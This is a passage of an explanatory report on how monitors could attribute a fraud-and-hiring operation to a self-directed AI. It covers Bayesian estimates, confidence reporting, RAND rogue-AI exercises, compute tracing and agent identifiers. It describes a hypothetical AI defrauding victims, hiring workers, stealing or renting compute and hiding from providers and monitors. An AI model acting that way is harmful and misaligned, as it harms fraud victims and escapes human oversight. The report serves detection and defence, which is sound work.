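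Human Rights Watch concluded that the employer appeared to be a security company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates, which denies giving the RSF military support. Its investigators had personnel forms, a job offer signed by the company's managing director and an interview with a former employee. They also matched one fighter's phone videos with satellite images of a base in Bossaso, Somalia. The New Arab's *UAE-backed Colombian mercenaries gave key support to RSF in El Fasher seizure* (2026) reports that the Conflict Insights Group separately used data from more than 50 of the fighters' phones to trace them to military hubs linked to the Emirates.

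Norrel's guards also work for a distant firm that hides its ownership. But their phones would show that they had never left town, and nobody could find the person whose name is on their contracts. Investigators might still suspect a state, because a state that hires through a front company wants its role to be this hard to trace.

A UN panel would get involved only if the country were under sanctions, and then perhaps because of the guards' rifles. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2024), from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, explains how such a panel weighs evidence. The experts prefer verified documents and their own inspections. When they can't inspect something, they look for several independent sources, and they don't use uncorroborated social media posts as evidence. Five of the six members must agree on the text, and all six must agree to any recommendation of sanctions.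 The panel normally gives people it intends to name a chance to reply.

The Libya panel also keeps lists of warning signs for ships and aircraft, such as uneconomic routes, unloading after dark and an operator without a website. It treats a carrier as suspicious only if several of these signs are present. Norrel would do well on a similar test for employers, since it has a website and answers its mail. It would also be easier to reach than many governments, since the panel sent 126 letters to states in about a year and had received 50 replies by its deadline.

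A panel could most easily meet its standard of proof against the militia. Witnesses know the commanders by name, and the port fee shows that the commanders knew about Norrel. In April 2026 the Libya panel made a similar finding, reporting that a Libyan militia, Subul al-Salam, had "functional control" over key parts of the operation that moved fighters, fuel and arms to the RSF, according to ADF Magazine (2026). Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) adds that the panel found five countries in breach of the arms embargo and three people personally responsible for violations. A finding that the militia had functional control over the port would also be correct in Norrel's case, but it would not establish who owns Norrel.

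A security firm that studied the fraud would come closest to noticing the AI. It would see fluent messages in several languages, perhaps match their style to a known model, and blame a gang that uses AI tools. That conclusion would fit earlier findings. ABC News' *How global scammers use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that an investigation by the Associated Press and Frontline found that American technology is driving the industrialization of fraud. Myanmar Witness has also found scam compounds advertising for "AI models," people who serve as the visible face of AI-enhanced fraud.

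### Five suspects and three findings

Suppose an investigator persuades the monitors to share their evidence. She lists five suspects: a state service, a criminal group, a militia, people running AI agents, and a self-directed AI. She counts a gang or government that leaves most of the work to AI agents as "people running AI agents," so the first three categories cover only groups that work mainly through human staff.

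She then picks out three findings:

- **Unseen employer:** None of the recruits has met anyone from Norrel, including the broker.
- **Constant instructions:** Messages copied from the recruits' phones show detailed instructions at all hours, in four languages, for 60 days.
- **Computing purchases:** After wages and rent, the money goes to companies that rent out servers or sell access to AI models. None of it visibly enriches a person.

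She estimates how likely each finding would be if each suspect were responsible. These estimates and the starting probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has the data to measure them.

| | State service | Criminal group | Militia | People running AI agents | Self-directed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 35% | 35% | 20% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Chance of unseen employer | 30% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
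| Chance of constant instructions | 5% | 5% | 1% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of computing purchases | 5% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 50% |

If a militia were responsible, she puts the chance of an unseen employer at only 10 percent, because people in a small town usually know the commanders. For an AI, that chance is below 100 percent because it could hire a manager whom the recruits took for their employer. She puts the chance of the computing purchases at 1 percent if a criminal group were responsible, because such a group rarely leaves its members with nothing. A state might let an operation pay for itself, and people running AI agents might put two months' earnings back into the business. An AI would need computing but might steal it, or spend its money on something else.

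To apply Bayes' rule, she multiplies each suspect's probability by the chance of the finding if that suspect were responsible, then divides each product by their total so the results add up to 100 percent. For the unseen employer, the products are 0.105 for a state, 0.175 for a criminal group, 0.02 for a militia, 0.0495 for people running AI agents and 0.0009 for a self-directed AI. The total is 0.3504, so the self-directed AI's new probability is 0.0009 ÷ 0.3504, or 0.26 percent. She uses the new probabilities as the starting point for the next finding.

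| Suspect | Start | After unseen employer | After constant instructions | After computing purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | 35% | 30% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Criminal group | 35% | 50% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Militia | 20% | 5.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| People running AI agents | 9.9% | 14% | 73% | 74% |
| Self-directed AI | 0.1% | 0.26% | 1.3% | 13% |

The constant instructions make it likely that AI agents are doing the work. But she thinks the instructions are equally likely whether or not a person is in charge, so people running AI agents remain 55 times as likely as a self-directed AI. She thinks the computing purchases are 10 times as likely if no person is in charge, which reduces the ratio from 55 to 5.5.

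If Norrel were a self-directed AI, the investigator would therefore probably find the machine and wrongly assume that a person was behind it. This mistake would be reasonable because, if these estimates were right, about 74 of every 100 cases with the same three findings would involve people running AI agents and 13 would involve a self-directed AI. It would also be hard to correct, because most of what she believed about the operation would be true, and she could explain her failure to find the owner by assuming he was careful.

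She would have reached a very different answer if the monitors had not shared their evidence. A human rights investigator who knew only that the recruits had never met their employer would put a criminal group first, at 50 percent. Someone who had only the copied messages would put people running AI agents first, at 68 percent. A blockchain analyst who had only the computing purchases would put a state service first, at 62 percent. All three would have put a self-directed AI below 2 percent, despite starting from the same probabilities and reasoning correctly.

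### How much depends on the numbers

Some of the estimates matter far more than others.

| Change to the calculation | People running AI agents | Self-directed AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 13% |
| Constant instructions 30% likely from a criminal group, not 5% | 63% | 12% |
| Computing purchases 20% likely from people running AI agents, not 5% | 92% | 4% |
| Self-directed AI starts at 1%, people running AI agents at 9% | 31% | 63% |
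| Self-directed AI starts at 0.01%, people running AI agents at 9.99% | 84% | 1.5% |

The investigator may well have underestimated how easily a criminal group could send instructions around the clock. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists about detecting AI systems operating outside human control, rates nonstop activity as weak evidence because it is easy to imitate. Scam compounds already run almost nonstop. Myanmar Witness collected accounts of 18-hour shifts in which one worker handles four to 22 phones, and it cites a UN estimate that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries are forced to work in the region's scam operations. A large gang could easily cover four languages.

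Even so, raising that estimate from 5 to 30 percent hardly affects the result for a self-directed AI. A criminal group would be the most likely explanation after the messages, at 53 percent, but its probability would fall to 17 percent after the computing purchases because a gang would normally pay its members.

The probability of a self-directed AI depends much more on how often people who run AI agents would spend everything on computing. The investigator chose 5 percent, but a fast-growing young business may pay its owner nothing for months, and a fraudulent business might do the same. If the true figure were 20 percent, the probability of a self-directed AI would fall to 4 percent. She could improve her 5 percent estimate by checking where the money had gone after 60 days in solved cases of AI-assisted fraud.

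The starting probability matters most, and investigators who agree about all the evidence could still disagree about Norrel because of it. One who began by giving a self-directed AI a 1 percent chance would end by thinking it the most likely suspect, while one who began at 0.01 percent would still consider it very unlikely. Published reports would be easier to compare if investigators stated their starting probabilities, because readers could then substitute their own.

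The calculation also assumes that, for each suspect, the findings are independent of one another, which is probably wrong. A person who takes care never to meet his recruits is also likely to hide his income. The investigator estimates that half of the people who run AI agents would stay out of sight and that 5 percent would leave a money trail that ends in computing. If all of that 5 percent were among the half who stay out of sight, the chance of finding such a trail would be 10 percent instead of 5 once she knew that nobody had met the employer. Making the same adjustment for all five suspects lowers the probability that the actor is a self-directed AI from 13 percent to 7.

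A record of who gave the AI agents their task would change the answer most. If the model's provider opened its logs and they showed that agents did run Norrel, that would rule out the three suspects that rely on human staff. People running AI agents would then be the leading suspect, by 5.5 to 1. One authentic message in which a person ordered the operation would then settle the matter.

Suppose instead that the logs covered 90 percent of the activity and contained no such message. If finding no message were 10 times as likely without a person in charge as with one, as in the earlier example of incomplete records, the probability of a self-directed AI would rise to about 65 percent. It would rise much less if the agents' first day was missing from the logs.

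Outside monitors can't demand those logs, but they can keep watching the payments. If a large sum went from Norrel's addresses to someone who had done no visible work for it, the investigator would have to withdraw her finding that nobody was getting rich.

### Would the computing give it away?

This case may overstate how hard the AI would be to find. An AI can't run without chips, electricity and money, and machines break down. Bollinger and colleagues similarly argue that an agent can't fully escape its need for physical resources, even if its messages look normal. A monitor who looked for those resources might not need to interpret anyone's messages.

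This objection is strongest if the AI keeps its own computers in the town. It would then need reliable power, cooling, spare parts and someone to fit them. Satellite analysts already spot some of these things. FRONTLINE reports that C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks, examined 21 known scam compounds in Myanmar and found construction or expansion at 14, along with some new solar panels. Panels alone would not reveal an AI, since scam compounds install them too. But a small building that used far more electricity than its phones and lights required would be worth inspecting, and the technician who repaired the machines could describe them.

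Large purchases of chips are also hard to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance? (2026)* argues that financial and procurement intelligence is very well suited to finding secret projects to train AI models across many sites. It cites an estimate that illicitly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost about $441 million. A buyer spending that much would need many suppliers and staff, any of whom might reveal the project.

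But Norrel doesn't have to train a model or own a computer. It can rent computing in another country, where the company that owns the machines also powers and repairs them. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might write 5 million tokens a day for around $75. At that rate, $441 million would pay for nearly 6 million days of one agent's writing, though the real bill would be higher because the agent would also have to pay for the text it reads.

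Suppose Norrel runs 10 such agents for 60 days, at a computing cost of $45,000. If its 23 employees each earn $300 a month, their wages for the same period total $13,800. Computing would be its largest expense, but the bill would be similar to a small software company's. The only part of this visible in the port town would be a few dishes on the roofs.

The companies that sell the computing would see its use, but they might not find it unusual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* reports that cloud providers already use billing records to detect fraud. It also discusses rules that would require providers to verify large customers' identities, and notes that a customer refused by one provider can split its purchases among several providers or countries. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains (2026)* reports that critics consider such checks incompatible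 with privacy rules. It also says that even heavy use of AI for harmful purposes probably would not stand out to a provider.

An AI would leave traces, as the objection says, but the people watching the collapsed state are badly placed to see them. They know about the guards and the leases, while a provider abroad knows it has a customer who pays on time. Neither has an obvious reason to contact the other. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the companies that run leading AI models, because there are few such companies. But most outside monitors can't see that traffic, and a customer can currently buy access under a pseudonym.

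If Norrel pays its clerks and its computing suppliers from the same group of addresses, blockchain analysts can start with a clerk's wages and follow the money to the suppliers. A test purchase would identify a supplier's address. Dividing the purchases among five suppliers would make Norrel a smaller customer to each, but analysts would still see five payments from one source. They could then give each supplier the dates and amounts of its payments, and the supplier could match them to an account.

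Monitors could also check whether the size of Norrel's bill fits its visible activity. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees considered a similar mismatch, between an operation's abilities and its apparent goals, to be among the most reliable signs of an AI outside human control. Suppose the messages to Norrel's employees and the fraud victims come to about 2 million tokens a day, which would cost $30 at the same price, but Norrel spends $750. The other $720 might pay for something the monitors have not found, but it might also have an ordinary explanation. Models often write far more while reasoning than they send to anyone, and Norrel might be reselling access to other customers.

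Analysts who found no computing purchases could not rule out an AI. The investigator gave a self-directed AI a 50 percent chance of leaving a trail of such purchases, so a thorough search that found none would lower the probability that an AI was responsible only from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. If the objection were right and an AI would leave this trail 95 percent of the time, the same search would lower the probability to 0.07 percent. That figure would be hard to justify, because an AI could use stolen computing or pay through an account that the analysts had not connected to Norrel. If the computing were stolen, the first sign might be a complaint from a company on another continent about an unexpectedly large cloud bill.

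## Reporting an uncertain finding and choosing a response

The investigator in the Norrel case thinks there is a 13 percent chance that nobody directs the AI agents. Before she publishes that figure, she has to explain how confident she is in it. Intelligence agencies and many security firms distinguish how likely a conclusion is from how confident they are in it, which depends on the quality of the evidence. For example, someone might give a coin from a bank and a magician's coin the same 50 percent chance of landing heads, but with high confidence for the first and low confidence for the second, because examining the magician's coin could change the estimate completely.

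### High, moderate and low confidence

US intelligence agencies use three levels of confidence. Under their 2018 guidance on cyber attribution, the highest level requires that no reasonable alternative remains.

| Confidence | What it requires | What might support it for a self-directed AI |
|---|---|---|
| High | Good evidence from several sources and no reasonable alternative | Nearly complete provider records, including the first day, with no order from a person |
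| Moderate | Credible evidence that still needs more corroboration | Partial logs in which agents choose the operation themselves |
| Low | Fragmentary or doubtful evidence | Messages and payments alone |

Monitors without provider records could almost never have high confidence that an AI was self-directed, because messages and payments can't rule out that a careful person gave it one order and then kept quiet. Monitors could still have high confidence in narrower conclusions, such as that one employer hired everyone.

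Agencies can assign different confidence levels to the same judgment. In January 2017, three US agencies judged that Russia's president had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in this judgment, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Readers can't resolve such a disagreement unless the agencies publish their evidence.

### Machine-operated, principal unknown

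US agencies also attach percentages to words. "Very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 percent. With these terms, the investigator could report her conclusions about Norrel separately:

| Question | Answer | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the fraud pay for the hiring? | Yes | Very likely | High |
| Do AI agents do most of the work? | Yes | Very likely (87%) | Moderate |
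| Is the AI self-directed? | Probably not | Very unlikely (13%) | Low |
| Who is the principal? | Unknown | | |

The 87 percent chance that AI agents are doing the work combines the chance that people are running them (74 percent) with the chance of a self-directed AI (13 percent). It also depends much less on her guesses than the 13 percent does. Across the five versions of her calculation, it stays between 75 and 96 percent, while the chance of a self-directed AI ranges from 1.5 to 63 percent.

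She should therefore report "machine-operated, principal unknown" as a separate finding. If she filed Norrel under "criminal group", nobody would look for an AI, and if she filed it under "unknown", she would leave out her best-supported conclusion about how it works. The finding also gives AI companies a reason to search their records and blockchain analysts a reason to look for payments to computing suppliers.

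If a monitor reports that AI agents carried out the activity, a government or gang caught using them could quote the finding as proof that the agents acted alone. Journalists might also leave out the caveat that someone may be directing them. The monitor can reduce both risks by writing plainly that she does not know who directs the agents, or whether anyone does, and by listing the remaining suspects with their probabilities.

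Official definitions mostly exclude uncertain findings. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines a "control incident" as one where AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A company with its own logs can check this, but an outside monitor usually can't, so most cases that outsiders find would not qualify until a company had confirmed them.

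### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

A government that receives an uncertain finding may have to act before anyone can improve it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise that the American research organization RAND held over two months from spring 2025. Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players across all four runs, seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each run, they played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis.

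In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

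The players wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

| Suspect | Preferred response | What the players wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since it was the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Rapid, close cooperation |

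A government can't easily mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking China to help lock down networks. The players therefore wanted a way to trace AI agents quickly to their origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information. They also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

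In the second turn, the players knew the agents were responsible and wanted to attack them, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had already spread so far.

Smith and colleagues provide good evidence that attribution would matter in such a crisis, but the exercise did not test whether anyone could achieve it, because the organizers told the players who was responsible. The players also had reason to suspect an AI from the start. The first turn already raised the possibility of shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. The exercise was part of a series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), and RAND had invited many of the players because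 they worked on AI policy. Monitors who come across Norrel would not have these hints.

The attack was also sudden and very large. A government would have to respond at once to twenty-six deaths, but it would not convene the Principals Committee because someone had rented four buildings and paid wages unusually punctually. A test closer to the monitors' task would give players two months of dull, partly contradictory reports, make an AI responsible in only some runs, and withhold the answer until the players had published a finding.

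RAND's European branch ran three more exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The scenario named the type of culprit and the model, so these exercises tested attribution even less than the American ones did.

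They are more informative about what happens after monitors identify the model. The ministers could not reliably assess its risks themselves and relied on what the developer chose to share, which might be biased. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. In the second turn, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT's developer. Without agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A slow operation like Norrel might never cross such a threshold.

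### Measures that make sense whoever is responsible

In Robot Insurgency, the players also looked for "no-regret" measures, meaning those they would take regardless of who had attacked. They proposed better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Defenders against ordinary intrusions can work in the same way. In December 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on defending against attacks by AI agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to the growing number of these attacks. A company can cut off an intruder's access without knowing who sent it, as Hugging Face did in July.

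These measures still have drawbacks. Isolating a data center cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong, and switching off a server may destroy the only record of who gave the agents their task. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices include collecting and retaining evidence as well as shutting down unwanted activity. Investigators should copy the logs before they turn anything off, unless the delay would let someone get hurt.

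In the Norrel case, monitors could warn the public about the fake investment websites, keep copies of messages and payment records, and ask the stablecoin's issuer to freeze stolen money. These steps would be sensible whether the employer was a gang, a state or an AI. Freezing the money is the riskiest step, because 23 employees might go unpaid and the armed guards might blame whoever had talked to investigators. The public warning would help victims without endangering any employee.

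### Which mistake costs more

How sure monitors need to be depends on what they intend to do. Let p be the probability that a suspect is responsible, B the benefit of acting if that is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false. Acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or in other words if

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose the investigator wants to ask a computing supplier to check Norrel's account. If finding a self-directed AI would do 50 times as much good as a pointless check would do harm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 percent. The 13 percent probability she gives a self-directed AI is well above that. Suppose instead that she wants to publicly accuse a foreign government, and a false accusation would do 20 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95 percent, and she gives a state service less than 10 percent.

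The numbers are invented, but the thresholds should be far apart because some mistakes do much more harm than others. A supplier that checks an account unnecessarily loses a few hours. A government that wrongly blames another state may sanction or retaliate against people who did nothing. The Pentagon wrongly suspected Iraq in 1998 while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on it. In RAND's scenario, wrongly blaming China could start a war and lose the partner whose help the players most wanted against the AI.

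Wrongly blaming an AI can also do harm. If China had carried out the attack and American officials blamed a rogue AI, they might ask China for help and show it where their networks were weak. In the Norrel case, a gang could go on stealing while police looked for an AI system without an owner. The public might also ignore the next warning, even if it were correct.

The harm from a mistake therefore depends mostly on what people do about the finding. Weak evidence is enough to justify a private request to a supplier, particularly since the request would also help if people were running the agents. A public announcement that an AI is acting for itself needs much stronger evidence, though usually less than an accusation that could lead to military action. Waiting for certainty is also risky, because an unsupervised AI could keep earning money and hiring people in the meantime.

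### Four proposals to make recognition likelier

Several proposals could give monitors better evidence or a better way to use it. They differ in how much they depend on the company that runs the model.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Would it work against a model run outside any provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for AI agents | A few products have them; standards are still under discussion | Only where other services insist on an identifier |
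| A channel for asking AI companies | No dedicated channel for outside monitors is publicly known | No, but companies that rent out servers could help |
| Shared incident alerts | A voluntary commitment without an agreed mechanism | Partly, because victims can still report |
| An AI entry in lists of actor types | Absent from the main lists | Yes, but it only records what monitors find |

### Identifiers for AI agents

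An aircraft has a tail number that links it to its maintenance and accident records. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose a similar identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. It would link to information such as past incidents and the identifiers of any agents that created the instance.

In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier with its calls. When victims complain, police follow the links back to the original agent and, with the AI companies' help, to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could also trace internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time. Identifiers would be more useful to monitors in a collapsed state, who can't order a trace. If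 Norrel's messages carried identifiers, monitors who had two clerks' phones could see at once whether the same agent had written to both.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that identifiers could also connect an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer (the company that runs it). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it when necessary. Investigators would then have someone to question, but that person may not have ordered the activity, because an agent that had started acting for itself might still carry its owner's valid identifier.

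Few agents identify themselves reliably today. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that most do not disclose by default that they are AI. Only seven publish both a stable name for their web traffic and the internet addresses they use, which websites can use to check their identity. Six identify their traffic as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where they came from.

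Honest agents can also lose access to websites by identifying themselves. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 10,000 of the most popular websites with software that changed only the name it gave. When it called itself ChatGPT's agent, it was refused by 21 percent of the sites that had admitted it as a browser. The software could not prove that identity because its requests did not come from OpenAI's computers. In a separate check with Claude, Anthropic's own page-fetching service retrieved 77 percent of the pages that websites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Agents would therefore have a better reason to identify themselves if websites could verify the claim.

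Standards for identifying AI agents are still at an early stage. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the subject came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical internet standards. The US standards agency NIST published design principles in October in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing AI agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

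Even a good identifier system could mislead investigators. If an attacker stole an innocent user's identifier, police might accuse that user, so Chan and colleagues advise against treating identifiers as conclusive evidence. They also have not worked out a solution for people who run models themselves. They suggest a free service that issues identifiers automatically, but it would only work for agents whose owners want an identifier.

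Banks, telephone companies and job sites could refuse to serve agents without identifiers. Chan and colleagues think such requirements make the most sense for large payments and for contacting people, which are the two things Norrel does most. But a service can apply the rule only if it recognizes that a customer is an agent, and an agent that hires people could have an employee deal with the service.

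### Asking AI companies directly

Outside monitors could learn much more if they could ask AI companies whether an operation was running on their models. The investigator might send each company the dates and amounts of Norrel's payments and a few of its messages. Staff would search their records and reply that they had found a match, found none, or could not tell. They would not have to name the customer. After a match, the company could read the agents' instructions itself, close the account if necessary and pass the case to the police.

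The Hugging Face case is a good argument for such a channel, because OpenAI discovered that it was responsible only after the two companies compared credentials. The US agencies' practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but these practices are voluntary and mainly concern companies that train or test agents and already know that something has gone wrong. An outside monitor needs a way to ask a company about suspicious activity before the company knows there is a problem.

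A negative answer would prove little. Suppose the participating companies run the models behind 60 percent of operations like Norrel, and their searches find 80 percent of those. If AI agents are running Norrel, there is only a 48 percent chance of a match. Finding none would lower the investigator's estimate that AI agents do the work from 87 to 78 percent. A negative answer would be even weaker evidence if a company searched carelessly because it feared liability. The European exercises had the same weakness, since governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share.

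The channel would also be open to abuse. A repressive government could pose as a monitor to find out whether a dissident group used a company's model. Companies would need to vet the people who ask, keep a record of requests and refuse to search on suspicion alone.

If Norrel ran an open-weight model, its developer would have no records to search, so the channel should also include companies that rent out servers. If Norrel owned its computers, the only company to ask might be the one that sold the hardware.

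### Shared alerts and the Paris Call

Monitors often hold different parts of the evidence, as in the Norrel case. Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes a similar problem with AI-enabled cyberattacks, where each group sees only a fragment. It argues that the most serious governance gap is a lack of evidence about actual misuse, because most work so far has gone into testing models before release.

On November 9, 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) starts from the premise that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the full text, calls for rapid alert systems and recognizes the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control incidents". It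 is much vaguer about how to do this, and the signatories commit only to recognizing the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

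For outside monitors, who would share information is as important as who signs. The text mentions sharing between companies and governments, among governments, and among AI companies. It does not mention journalists, UN panels or human rights investigators, who might be the first to hear about a strange employer in a collapsed state. An alert system would help them more if they could both submit reports and receive them.

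The reporting system would also need to accept incomplete cases. A security firm could report fluent fraud messages from the port town, a blockchain analyst wages paid from the same addresses, and a cloud company stolen computing. None of these would count as a control incident by itself, but together they might justify an investigation. These reports could work even against a model run outside any provider, because victims, employees and suppliers would still have evidence to report. Too many weak reports would make the useful ones hard to find, so the system would need a standard way to state confidence and staff to compare cases.

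### A place for AI in lists of actor types

The easiest proposal is to change the lists that monitors already use, none of which has a category for an AI acting for itself. An entry called "AI" would have the same fault as Sysdig's "agentic threat actor", which doesn't show whether anyone sent the agent. Separate fields for the operator and the principal would be better. Norrel's operator would then be "AI agents, moderate confidence" and its principal "unknown", and an analyst could update either without changing the other.

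The maintainers of conflict datasets such as ACLED or UCDP could add a provisional flag to their existing entries for unidentified groups, which would keep their older statistics comparable with new ones. They wouldn't need permission from an AI company, and the flag would work equally well for a model on a private server.

The change would not help anyone detect an AI, and it could make mistakes more common at first. In the earlier example of 10,000 activity clusters, only about 2 percent of the flags from a fairly accurate test were correct. If analysts entered every flag as an AI case, the database would greatly exaggerate their number, and later investigators might use it to justify a higher starting probability. Maintainers should therefore mark each entry as provisional, keep the evidence with it, and correct the entry if a human principal turns up. After a few years, even a list made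 up mostly of corrected entries would give investigators a record they now lack of how often apparent AI cases turn out to have a person behind them.
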